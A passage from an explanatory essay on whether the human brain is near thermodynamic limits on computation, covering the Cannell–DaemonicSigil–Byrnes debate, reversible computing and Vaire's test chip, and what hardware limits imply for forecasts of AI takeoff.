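A particular AI may also use more computation than the brain. Byrnes's main source of doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with much more hardware. Language models may already be compensating with more data. Cannell estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²¹ to 10²² for the language areas of a human brain over about thirty years, and used at least 100 times as much text as a person encounters.

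Current models are also far too large for one gaming card. Kimi K2.5's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which would fill the memory of 21 RTX 4090s. This is five times Byrnes's revised limit for everything a person knows, but storing one byte for every synapse in a human brain would take 200 times as much memory as Kimi's weights.

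## Whether the brain is already near the physical limit

A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Hardware can keep improving long after a machine first matches a brain if physics allows the same computation on a millionth of that power, but it will have little room to improve if the brain is already close to the limit.

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to cause human extinction, estimated that the brain computes about half a million times (nearly six orders of magnitude) less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit. He reasoned that a brain has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and considers it badly wrong. He had calculated in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the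 limit for its size.

Cannell's forecast of how fast AI will advance depends on how close the brain is to the physical limit. If the brain is six orders of magnitude short of it, hardware would keep improving for perhaps two more decades after machines match the brain, and AI systems that improve their own hardware might make that progress much faster. Forecasters call such a jump a hard takeoff, or "foom", which *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) describes as going from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days. If the brain is already near the limit, Cannell expects a slower takeoff.

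### Cannell's three costs

Both sides of the dispute measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Landauer's bound at room temperature is 0.018 eV, which both sides round to 0.02 eV.

If only 0.02 eV protects a bit, heat flips it about half the time. At 0.1 eV the chance is about one in fifty, and at 1 eV it is about 2 in 10¹⁷. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV as the energy a reliable bit needs, some fifty times Landauer's bound. Limiting a chip as fast as an H100 to one error a year takes even more, about 1.6 eV per bit.

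A synapse does analogue multiplication, scaling an incoming signal by its own strength. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses do this to about 8 bits, or 256 levels. The number of charged particles in the signal fluctuates at random by roughly its square root. Telling 256 levels apart therefore takes about 256² = 65,536 particles, because the fluctuation is then 256 particles, the size of one level. (Cannell's more careful formula gives about 100,000.) At 0.1 eV per particle, a multiplication takes about 6,600 eV. He estimates that the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these a second, which would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

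Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use 0.1 to 1 eV apiece to pass a bit to the next tile. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits a second, which needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The minimum totals 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts, so the brain would use 5 to 50 times the minimum.

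The result depends heavily on the assumed precision, since each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements that put average synaptic precision at around 5 bits, and a 5-bit multiplication needs only about 1,000 particles and 100 eV. But he argues that the most precise synapses use so much more energy that they account for most of the total.

### Getting the energy back

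*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (April 2023), by DaemonicSigil, a user of the forum LessWrong, disputes all three costs.

A bit may need a barrier of 1 eV to keep it stable, but erasing the bit does not have to turn all of that energy into heat. In a later post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil describes a procedure that lowers the barrier and then slowly raises the energy of the unwanted state. A particle in that state has time to move to the other side before the procedure uses much energy lifting it. The procedure erases the bit with high reliability and releases heat on the order of kT, not 40 kT.

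Cannell objects that moving the barrier is an operation on a bit and must use just as much energy. DaemonicSigil answers that the barrier moves the same way whatever the bit's value, so its movement leaves no information to erase. This answer seems right, and Landauer's analysis relies on the same assumption.

However, the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the order of the steps. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) showed that if the sequence of controls is the same forwards and backwards, reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's bound, and the energy needed grows without limit as errors approach zero. An asymmetric sequence avoids this extra energy use. One example is lowering the barrier, raising one side, restoring the barrier and lowering the side again, which is a different procedure when reversed.

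Experiments, including the one with a nanomagnetic bit, have come close to the bound. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of the heat from erasing a single bit. The physicists used a tiny bead that a laser held in one of two wells.

The computer scientist Michael Frank, whose work Cannell had cited in support of the 1 eV figure, joined the discussion and explained that he had been describing conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding all of its signal energy. More complicated procedures can get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. This supports DaemonicSigil's position on the physics, and also Cannell's view that hardware exploiting it is difficult to build.

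### The same multiplication, three ways

DaemonicSigil also points out that a machine doesn't have to use many particles to multiply. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital machine that multiplies them and then erases both needs to dissipate at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. This assumes the intermediate steps erase nothing, which requires reversible logic, meaning circuits that keep enough information to undo each step.

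A conventional digital multiplier falls in between. It needs about 1,200 transistors for 8-bit numbers, by the scaling used earlier for the CMOS ceiling. If between a tenth and a half of them switch, and each switch uses 1 eV plus 10 eV for ten short pieces of wire, the number Cannell suggests, the multiplication uses 1,300 to 6,600 eV.

| Method | Energy per multiplication | Power for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ a second | A 10-watt brain uses |
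|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, losing only the 16 input bits | 0.32 eV | 5 to 50 microwatts | 200,000 to 2 million times as much |
| Digital, conventional switches and wires | 1,300 to 6,600 eV | 0.02 to 1 watt | 10 to 500 times as much |
| Analogue, 8-bit | 6,600 eV | 0.1 to 1 watt | 10 to 100 times as much |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the range in the top row, and Cannell's estimate is close to the range in the bottom row. The two figures differ by a factor of about 20,000. Nearly all of that difference depends on whether the machine dissipates its signal energy at every step, and hardly any comes from the choice between analogue and digital.

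This also helps with an objection raised in Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A commenter asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when each spike takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to cross a synapse, and thousands of ions that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that an analogue device needs many particles to do this precisely. His answer explains why an analogue synapse uses so many particles, but it does not show that physics requires them.

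### What a signal has to lose

The argument about wires progressed the most because it could be checked against ordinary cables. DaemonicSigil objects that physics sets no general minimum on the energy needed to move a bit.

Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (June 2023) that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. He therefore rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles. No tile holds an old bit that has to be overwritten, so he concludes that Landauer's argument does not apply.

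Byrnes attributes the energy losses in real chips to a mismatch of voltages. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they need.

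Avoiding this would take a different kind of switch, or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. One candidate for the switch is a mechanical lever, which needs only a hundredth of the voltage to move if it carries the charge of a hundred electrons instead of one. Byrnes thinks several such devices are physically sound but doubts manufacturers will put them into commercial chips soon.

A contributor called spxtr tested Cannell's bound on a thick coaxial cable, following a suggestion from Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS estimate. The calculation appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (July 2023). If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of this cable, about 0.9 watts turn into heat. The remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lowest figure of 10.

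Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off in which a thicker wire can use less energy but takes up more room. As evidence, he noted that nerve fibres and copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit per nanometre, although they developed independently. Byrnes considers this a coincidence. A millimetre of chip wire at 500 millivolts loses about 25 femtojoules per bit because of its capacitance, which is within Cannell's range and can be explained without thermodynamics.

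Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's theory and was sympathetic to it. After the contest he became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes won $150 each.

### A limit on conventional machines

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said that his claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, which include GPUs and brains. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He still considers reversible machines too speculative to affect near-term forecasts, because they would be large or slow and very sensitive to noise.

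He also thinks Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude are wrong if the claim is about conventional machines. In his view, if the claim is about reversible machines, Yudkowsky's complaint about pumping ions is irrelevant, and the improvement depends on hardware that nobody yet knows how to build.

DaemonicSigil answers that a claim about conventional machines is no longer about thermodynamics. The second law has survived several revolutions in physics, so a limit that follows from it is very unlikely to be overturned. Cannell's limit also depends on future inventors never making superconducting or optical wires practical and never finding a third option. That makes it an engineering limit, like the 65-nanometre barrier in chip printing. Yudkowsky wrote about the thermodynamic limit, and his number for it is about right, even if his explanation was incomplete.

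Cannell's narrower claim holds up better. By his figures, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin already performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ at peak speed, although on 4-bit numbers. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, Ho and colleagues' ceiling for CMOS is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 8-bit numbers, or 12 to 120 times the brain's efficiency. With the more cautious assumptions about voltage and wire length, it would be about 3 to 30 times. Conventional silicon might therefore become one or two orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, but not six.

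The energy needed to move weights from memory would make this hard to achieve. Cannell calculates that a GPU simulating a brain-sized network would need about 3,000 joules to fetch all the weights from memory 3 centimetres away. Doing that 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. A chip with its weights built in, like the one from Taalas, has the same advantage.

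### Where the cortex spends its energy

Biologists have measured the brain's energy use more directly. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) separates the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication, which includes sending spikes along nerve fibres. It counts ATP, the molecule that delivers energy inside cells. It puts computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. The 2021 revision lowers computation to 0.1 watts and puts communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

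A separate estimate is close to this. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the power available for spikes at 3.7 watts. Each spike uses 23 picojoules, enough for nearly 8 billion bit erasures at Landauer's bound.

The brain uses very little of its energy on the task at hand. *How much energy does it take to think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports an analysis in which a brain working on a demanding task used 5% more energy than a resting one.

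Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the lowest possible energy per bit. Their earlier figures roughly account for this ratio. Dividing 0.2 watts among some 20 billion cortical neurons gives each one 10⁻¹¹ watts. At 7 bits a second, each bit takes 1.4 × 10⁻¹² joules, or about 5 × 10⁸ times the minimum, kT ln 2, at body temperature.

This energy budget supports arguments on both sides. The cortex uses most of its energy for communication, and physics sets no general minimum on the energy communication requires, so a different technology could in principle avoid most of that use. But Levy and Calvert also argue that the brain's energy use for computation is optimal given the energy it uses for communication. That fits Cannell's view that evolution made good use of the materials available.

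### How much computation to credit

Levy and Calvert's gap is about 200 times Yudkowsky's, and other researchers have found almost no gap at all. All of them are in effect using one formula:

gap = power ÷ (bits erased per second × kT ln 2)

Estimates of the power range from about 0.1 to 20 watts. Estimates of the bits erased vary far more.

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, and they count 128 erased bits for each operation. Erasing those bits at Landauer's bound takes 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, only 1.26 times the minimum. *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, from Neuroscience News, reports the published version of the claim.

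Forecasts should not rely much on that number. A synapse with about 5 bits of precision does not do 64-bit arithmetic, and Ma and Guo come close to crediting the brain with all the arithmetic a computer would need to simulate it. If the brain instead did 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the same 3 watts would be about 63,000 times the minimum.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) also uses thermodynamics to constrain forecasts. It assumes 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts and a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per calculation.

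| Estimate | Power | Computation credited to the brain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | 3 watts | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 128 bits each | 1.26 |
| *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* | 10 watts | 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 1,000 |
| Cannell's operations at DaemonicSigil's minimum | 10 watts | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 8-bit multiplications a second | 200,000 to 2 million |
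| Levy and Calvert | 0.2 watts | 7 bits a second per neuron | about 10⁸ |

Whether even a single neuron runs near the physical limit can depend on how computation is defined. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) first found that a neuron uses more than 10⁸ times the minimum energy. They then attributed 99.998% of that energy to communication within the neuron and concluded that one aspect of its computation runs near the limit. Excluding the communication energy still leaves a factor of about 2,000, so the rest of the reduction must come from their new definition of what a neuron computes.

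In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist said scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes and so cannot even state the problem precisely. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly accepts efficiency comparisons only when they specify what is being counted, and treats Landauer's bound as a conceptual reference point. A direct estimate of what chips can do is therefore more useful for forecasting than a measured gap between the brain and the physical limit.

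### Speed and size

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell thinks this low speed is a sensible use of a small energy budget, because power rises in proportion to speed. Brain-like hardware that drew 10 watts at the brain's pace would draw 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. With 10 watts, a designer can build a slow machine with a huge memory or a fast one with a tiny memory, and Cannell argues that the large memory is better for learning.

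He also argues that heat prevents the brain from being much smaller. The brain gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre of surface. A brain a tenth as wide with the same power would give off 100,000, which he calculates would heat it to about 1,180 kelvin. His calculation assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation, but as one critic pointed out, blood cools brains and liquid or air cools chips, so the formula hardly applies to either. Nvidia already cools Rubin chips that give off about 1.4 million watts per square metre.

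Neither constraint matters much for a machine connected to the electricity grid. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 kilowatts costs a dollar an hour. If someone could build Cannell's hypothetical hardware, a brain that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would cost less in electricity than most people earn. Cannell expects speed to be the most important advantage of digital minds.

### From energy to takeoff

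Energy efficiency does little to limit how capable a machine can become if its owner can supply more energy. The human brain had to run on the food our ancestors could find and fit in a head that could pass through the birth canal. AI developers face neither constraint. One reader compared birds with jet aircraft, noting that birds may fly further on each calorie but jets are faster and carry more.

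Byrnes argued in the prize thread that an AI server could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour. Cannell replied that all the world's electricity, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million such servers. Even that many machines of human ability would be more than enough to transform the world.

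Cannell considered the supply of chips a more immediate bottleneck, and Byrnes agreed. In 2023 Cannell estimated that Nvidia made a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. xAI alone now has about that many, so the bottleneck has eased considerably in three years.

Cannell argues mainly against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within days, on the hardware it already has. This is a narrower claim than his critics sometimes assumed, since he does not deny that AI will surpass humans. But as one critic objected, the efficiency of the hardware does not bear directly on that scenario, because new code leaves the chip's energy per operation unchanged and the gain would have to come from better algorithms.

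Cannell answers that evolution shaped the brain's learning method along with its cells, so if the cells are efficient, the method probably is too. He adds that the success of large neural networks, which he says he predicted, supports this view, but he calls the software argument "softer and less quantitative". Critics replied that people differ enormously in what they can achieve even though their brains use about the same energy, which suggests that the brain's software could be better. Cannell attributes those differences to small variations in the brain that years of different training amplify.

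Byrnes asked why increases in brain size beyond the human level should not bring further gains. By Cannell's own account, humans gained language largely because their brains were larger than a chimpanzee's and trained for longer, so a brain three times the size of a human's might gain something comparable. Cannell expects such a brain to learn more skills but thinks a change as profound as language is rare and does not follow automatically from size. Nobody has built such a brain, and energy calculations cannot settle the disagreement.

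## Reversible computing: avoiding the heat limit at the price of extra steps

Much of the disagreement over the brain's efficiency was about whether a machine has to turn its signal energy into heat at every step. Reversible computers are designed to avoid this. They never discard information, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on their heat, and their circuits can recover most of the electric charge they use. But ordinary programs constantly discard information, so a reversible machine has to emulate them, which takes extra steps and memory. Its circuits also save energy only if they run slowly.

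### A gate that can run backwards

An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits of information per use if the inputs are random. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible gate needs as many output bits as input bits, and a different output for each combination of inputs.

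The best-known example is the Toffoli gate. It leaves its first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

Applying a Toffoli gate twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. If the first two bits are fixed at 1, the gate flips the third, acting as a NOT gate. AND and NOT are enough to build any digital circuit, so Toffoli gates can compute anything an ordinary chip can.

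The drawback is that reversible gates leave intermediate results behind. To find the AND of three bits, a first gate writes the AND of two of them to a scratch bit, and a second gate combines the scratch bit with the third and writes the answer to a different bit. The scratch bit still holds the intermediate result, and forcing it back to 0 would release heat. Repeating the first gate returns it to 0 without erasing information, but the job then takes three gates instead of two.

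### Compute, copy, run backwards

Landauer had considered a machine that keeps a record of everything it would otherwise throw away. He rejected the idea because the machine would eventually have to erase the record to free its memory. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the record without erasing it:

1. Run the program, and at each step write down which rule the machine applied.
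2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which loses no information.
3. Run the program backwards, using the record to undo each step and clearing each entry along the way.

This works because the machine's own computation produced the record, and running that computation in reverse can remove it. Only the input and the answer remain.

Bennett proved that a job of n steps with an answer of l symbols takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps this way. For 1,000 steps and a 10-symbol answer, that is 4,045 steps. A factor of two in this increase comes from splitting each step into two simpler ones, so the method itself doubles the work. Its memory requirement is worse because the record needs an entry for every step.

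The input and the answer still take up memory, and a machine that handles one request after another must eventually erase them. The heat this releases depends on their length, not on how many operations it takes to compute the answer. Llama 3.1 8B does about 16 billion operations to produce a token, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in its vocabulary. Erasing the token therefore means erasing about a billionth of a bit for each operation.

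### Trading time for memory

In 1989 Bennett published a method that needs far less memory but more steps. It divides the job into segments and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the machine's working memory) after each one.

With two segments, the machine runs the first and saves checkpoint 1, then runs the second and saves checkpoint 2. It then runs the first segment again to remove checkpoint 1, which is no longer needed. Two segments therefore take three runs. For four segments, the machine treats each pair as one large segment and repeats the procedure, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 runs. In general, 2ⁿ segments take 3ⁿ runs and at most n + 1 checkpoints at a time, counting the final one.

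For 1,024 segments, n is 10, and the machine makes 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer. Grouping the segments in larger sets reduces the overhead but requires more checkpoints:

| Grouping of 1,024 segments | Runs | Overhead | Checkpoints | Energy saving per step needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2,047 | 2 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 2 levels of 32 | 3,969 | 3.9 | 63 | 74% |
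| 5 levels of 4 | 16,807 | 16 | 16 | 94% |
| 10 levels of 2 | 59,049 | 58 | 11 | 98.3% |

The last column follows from a simple condition. A reversible machine uses less energy overall only if

energy per reversible step × overhead < energy per ordinary step

With an overhead of 58, each step has to use less than 1/58 of the ordinary energy to save energy overall. The requirement is usually stricter because each run also has to clear its own step-by-step record by the 1973 method, which doubles every overhead in the table. The overhead of 58 then becomes about 115, and the required energy saving per step becomes 99.1%.

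Using five more checkpoints than the leanest method cuts the overhead from a factor of 58 to 16, so a designer would rarely want the leanest one. But with any fixed grouping, the overhead grows with the length of the job. A job of a million segments, grouped in twos at each level, would take about 3,300 times as many runs as an ordinary computation. By contrast, the relative overhead of running x86 programs on an Arm chip stays about the same however long the program runs.

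Nobody has proved that general programs need this much extra work. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that one of Bennett's methods achieves the lowest possible product of time and memory, but its proof covers only special theoretical settings. A programmer who knows the task may do much better by finding an algorithm that creates few leftovers.

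A machine can also erase a checkpoint now and then. Erasing a million bits after every billion operations averages a thousandth of a bit per operation. The overhead then depends on the number of operations between erasures, not the length of the whole job. For practical machines, this seems better than avoiding erasure completely.

### Moving charge slowly

Reversible logic alone saves little energy in ordinary CMOS circuits, because each wire loses thousands of times Landauer's minimum whether or not the computation discards information. For now, recovering that energy matters far more than avoiding Landauer's limit.

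Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually instead of connecting the wire to the full voltage at once, so the wire's voltage keeps up and the difference between them stays small. If C is the wire's capacitance, R is the resistance in the charging path and the ramp lasts a time T, the current is CV ÷ T. Heat is current squared times resistance times time, which gives

heat = (CV ÷ T)² × R × T = (RC ÷ T) × CV²

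An abrupt switch loses ½CV², so by this formula the ramp loses less energy once T exceeds 2RC, as *Low-Energy and CPA-Resistant Adiabatic CMOS/MTJ Logic for IoT Devices* (2021) notes. A ramp lasting 20RC loses a tenth as much as an abrupt switch, and doubling its length halves the loss.

The supply then has to lower its voltage just as gradually to take the charge back. This step requires reversible logic. The falling supply must connect to wires that hold a 1 but not to wires that hold a 0, so the circuit needs other bits that determine each wire's value. If it has already discarded those bits, it cannot recover the charge safely. *RENESIS* (2026) states that no conducting path exists for the returning charge unless the circuit un-computes the state.

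Slowing the ramp reduces the total energy loss only up to a point, because a longer ramp allows more leakage. In a simple model, a ramp of duration T loses a share of the energy equal to RC ÷ T from the ramp plus T ÷ L from leakage, where L is the time a wire takes to lose its charge. The total is lowest when T is the square root of RC × L. If L is a million times RC, the best ramp lasts 1,000RC and loses 0.2% of the energy. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives a general limit of the same form, in which the smallest possible loss is proportional to the square root of the ratio between the two times.

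### Errors put some of the heat back

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls on a frictionless table, whose collisions would carry out a calculation without a power supply. Bennett calculated that even if the balls and table were perfect, the changing gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, uses this example to argue that a computer with no energy loss is practically impossible. Error correction could keep the balls on course, but it has to discard information about the errors, which releases heat.

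The minimum heat from correcting errors depends on how often they happen. If one operation in a million flips a bit at random, recording which ones did takes an average of about 0.00002 bits per operation. Erasing that record releases at least 0.00002 × kT ln 2 of heat per operation. Errors therefore rule out a machine that produces no heat, but this minimum is around 47,000 times lower than Landauer's bound for erasing a whole bit each time. Real error correction would also need extra circuits, which would probably use much more energy than this minimum.

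### Many slow chips

Halving the speed of an adiabatic chip halves the energy of each operation. Since the chip also does half as many operations a second, its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed for half the power (von Hippel, 2025, *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*). This arrangement suits AI because matrix multiplication splits easily among many processors. A long series of steps that depend on one another can't be split this way, so it would take twice as long.

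At present, the extra chips cost far more than the electricity they would save. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If a reversible chip had the same price and power as an H100, a buyer who replaced one fast chip with two slow ones would save electricity worth only a twentieth of the extra chip's price. The extra chip would pay for itself only if electricity were 20 times as expensive or chips were a twentieth of the price.

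A company that cannot get a larger grid connection might accept a worse trade-off between hardware and energy. But doubling the work done on a fixed supply of power takes four times as many chips, each running at half speed. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves some space and wiring but does not reduce the number that must be made.

The advantage grows with the size of the machine. Heat can leave only through the surface, so the work a very large conventional computer can do is limited in proportion to its surface area, A. A reversible computer can fill its volume, V, with processors and slow them down until the surface can remove the heat. If each processor runs at speed s, total work is proportional to V × s and total heat to V × s². Because the surface can remove heat only in proportion to A, s is at most about √(A ÷ V) and total work is at most about √(A × V). Earley proves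 that no reversible machine can scale better than this.

For a spherical machine, the work a conventional computer can do grows with the square of the radius, while the work a reversible one can do grows with the radius to the power 2.5. Making both machines 100 times as wide therefore increases the reversible machine's advantage tenfold. This is a strong theoretical argument for reversible computing in the long run, but it doesn't give the size at which a reversible machine made of today's transistors would overtake a conventional one.

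### What engineers have built

In the 1990s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built working reversible chips in CMOS. The extra components and longer wiring used up some of the energy the chips recovered (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*). Ordinary chips were also improving so quickly that companies had little reason to try something else.

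Vaire Computing, a London startup that Earley co-founded, made a new attempt in 2025 with a test chip called Ice River. Michael Frank, who had worked on the MIT chips as a student, designed the resonator, a circuit on the chip that passes energy back and forth between the supply and the logic. It produces a voltage that rises gradually, stays level while the logic uses it, and falls gradually. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple. The logic consisted of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row, made in an older 22-nanometre process.

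In May 2025 Vaire had only a simulation, which predicted a 50% saving from the resonator. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that when the company tested the chip in August, the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder at 500 megahertz, compared with 2 in simulation. The article describes these as multiples of the energy an ordinary circuit would waste, but no circuit can recover more energy than was there. The factors make sense as the ordinary circuit's energy divided by the new one's. On that reading, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder 29%, which agrees with Science News. The article also dates the announcement to March, two months before Kahn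 reported that nobody had evaluated the chip, so its other details deserve some caution.

A 29% saving is an achievement for a first chip. Four academics had told Kahn that even a large double-digit percentage would be significant. But a 1.41-fold gain is about what leading AI chips achieve in one year, and it falls short of the 50% saving needed to offset even a twofold emulation overhead. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire will put the reversible logic inside the chip and keep the outside conventional, so existing software can run unchanged. It does not plan to emulate whole programs in Bennett's way. Vaire's chip can discard information whenever it passes results to the conventional part, which limits the overhead but also the share of energy it can recover.

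It is also unclear how much of Ice River's saving depended on the reversible logic. Frank says a chip needs both reversible logic and an energy-recycling supply to reuse a meaningful amount of energy. But *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020) reports power savings of 20 to 30% on a 28-nanometre memory chip that used standard memory cells and only 2% more silicon. Memory is an easier case than logic, but the result suggests that savings of this size do not by themselves show that reversible computing works. Savings of 90% or more would be much better evidence, because a circuit that keeps discarding bits would be very unlikely to reach them.

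Simulated designs reach that range. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. If a working chip did as well, the 30-fold saving would exceed an overhead of 16, but not one of 58. *RENESIS* describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and checks whether the recovered energy outweighs the extra wires, leftover bits and backward steps. The tool should help designers find the tasks where reversible circuits save energy overall, probably repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

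Vaire planned for its second chip to have better logic and to compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and area. In 2025 the company expected to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. By late September 2026, its website listed an award and several articles from that year, but no measurements from a new chip. Von Hippel also mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. According to the ramp formula, a 4,000-fold saving would require each voltage change to last about 8,000RC, 400 times as long as the ramp that gives a tenfold saving.

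## From hardware limits to forecasts of AI capability

Reversible chips might one day exceed every limit on operations per joule that applies to ordinary chips. But even if forecasters knew an exact limit, they could not predict from it alone what AI will be able to do. They would also need to know how much software can improve and how much ability a given amount of computation produces, neither of which can be derived from physics.

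Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to estimate the total improvement possible if AI systems themselves wrote better software, designed better chips and built more of them, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the essay a rough research note. The essay sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and measures progress in effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in software the same as ten times as many chips.

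| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | A comparison with human learning, plus judgement |
| Better chips, current technology | about 2 | Ho and colleagues' ceiling for CMOS |
| Better chips, near Landauer's bound | about 6 | 10 bits erased per operation |
| More chips, energy captured on Earth | about 5 | Solar power and AI's share of electricity |
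| More chips, all the Sun's energy | 9 more | The Sun's total output |

Better software alone would raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Adding better chips would bring the total to 18, adding more chips on Earth would bring it to 23, and using all the Sun's energy would bring it to 32.

The estimate of gains from more chips is the easiest to check. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumes that share could rise 100-fold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so capturing all of it would add about nine more orders of magnitude. These estimates are not predictions of how much people will build.

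### Checking the chip figure

Landauer's bound allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, above the 10¹³ FLOP/J of today's chips.

The figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J was more than twice what Nvidia's Blackwell could do in FP8 when the essay appeared, but it is about right for Rubin. The allowance for intermediate steps is much too small. Forethought describes the result as a limit for non-reversible computing, but an ordinary multiplier also discards its intermediate results. A schoolbook multiplier for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates with one output each and 56 small adders with two, so it produces 176 bits. If it discards them all, the ceiling falls to about 2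 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude above today's chips. If it also turns each bit's whole energy barrier into heat, as CMOS does, the ceiling is about 3.5 orders above today's chips, before counting the wires.

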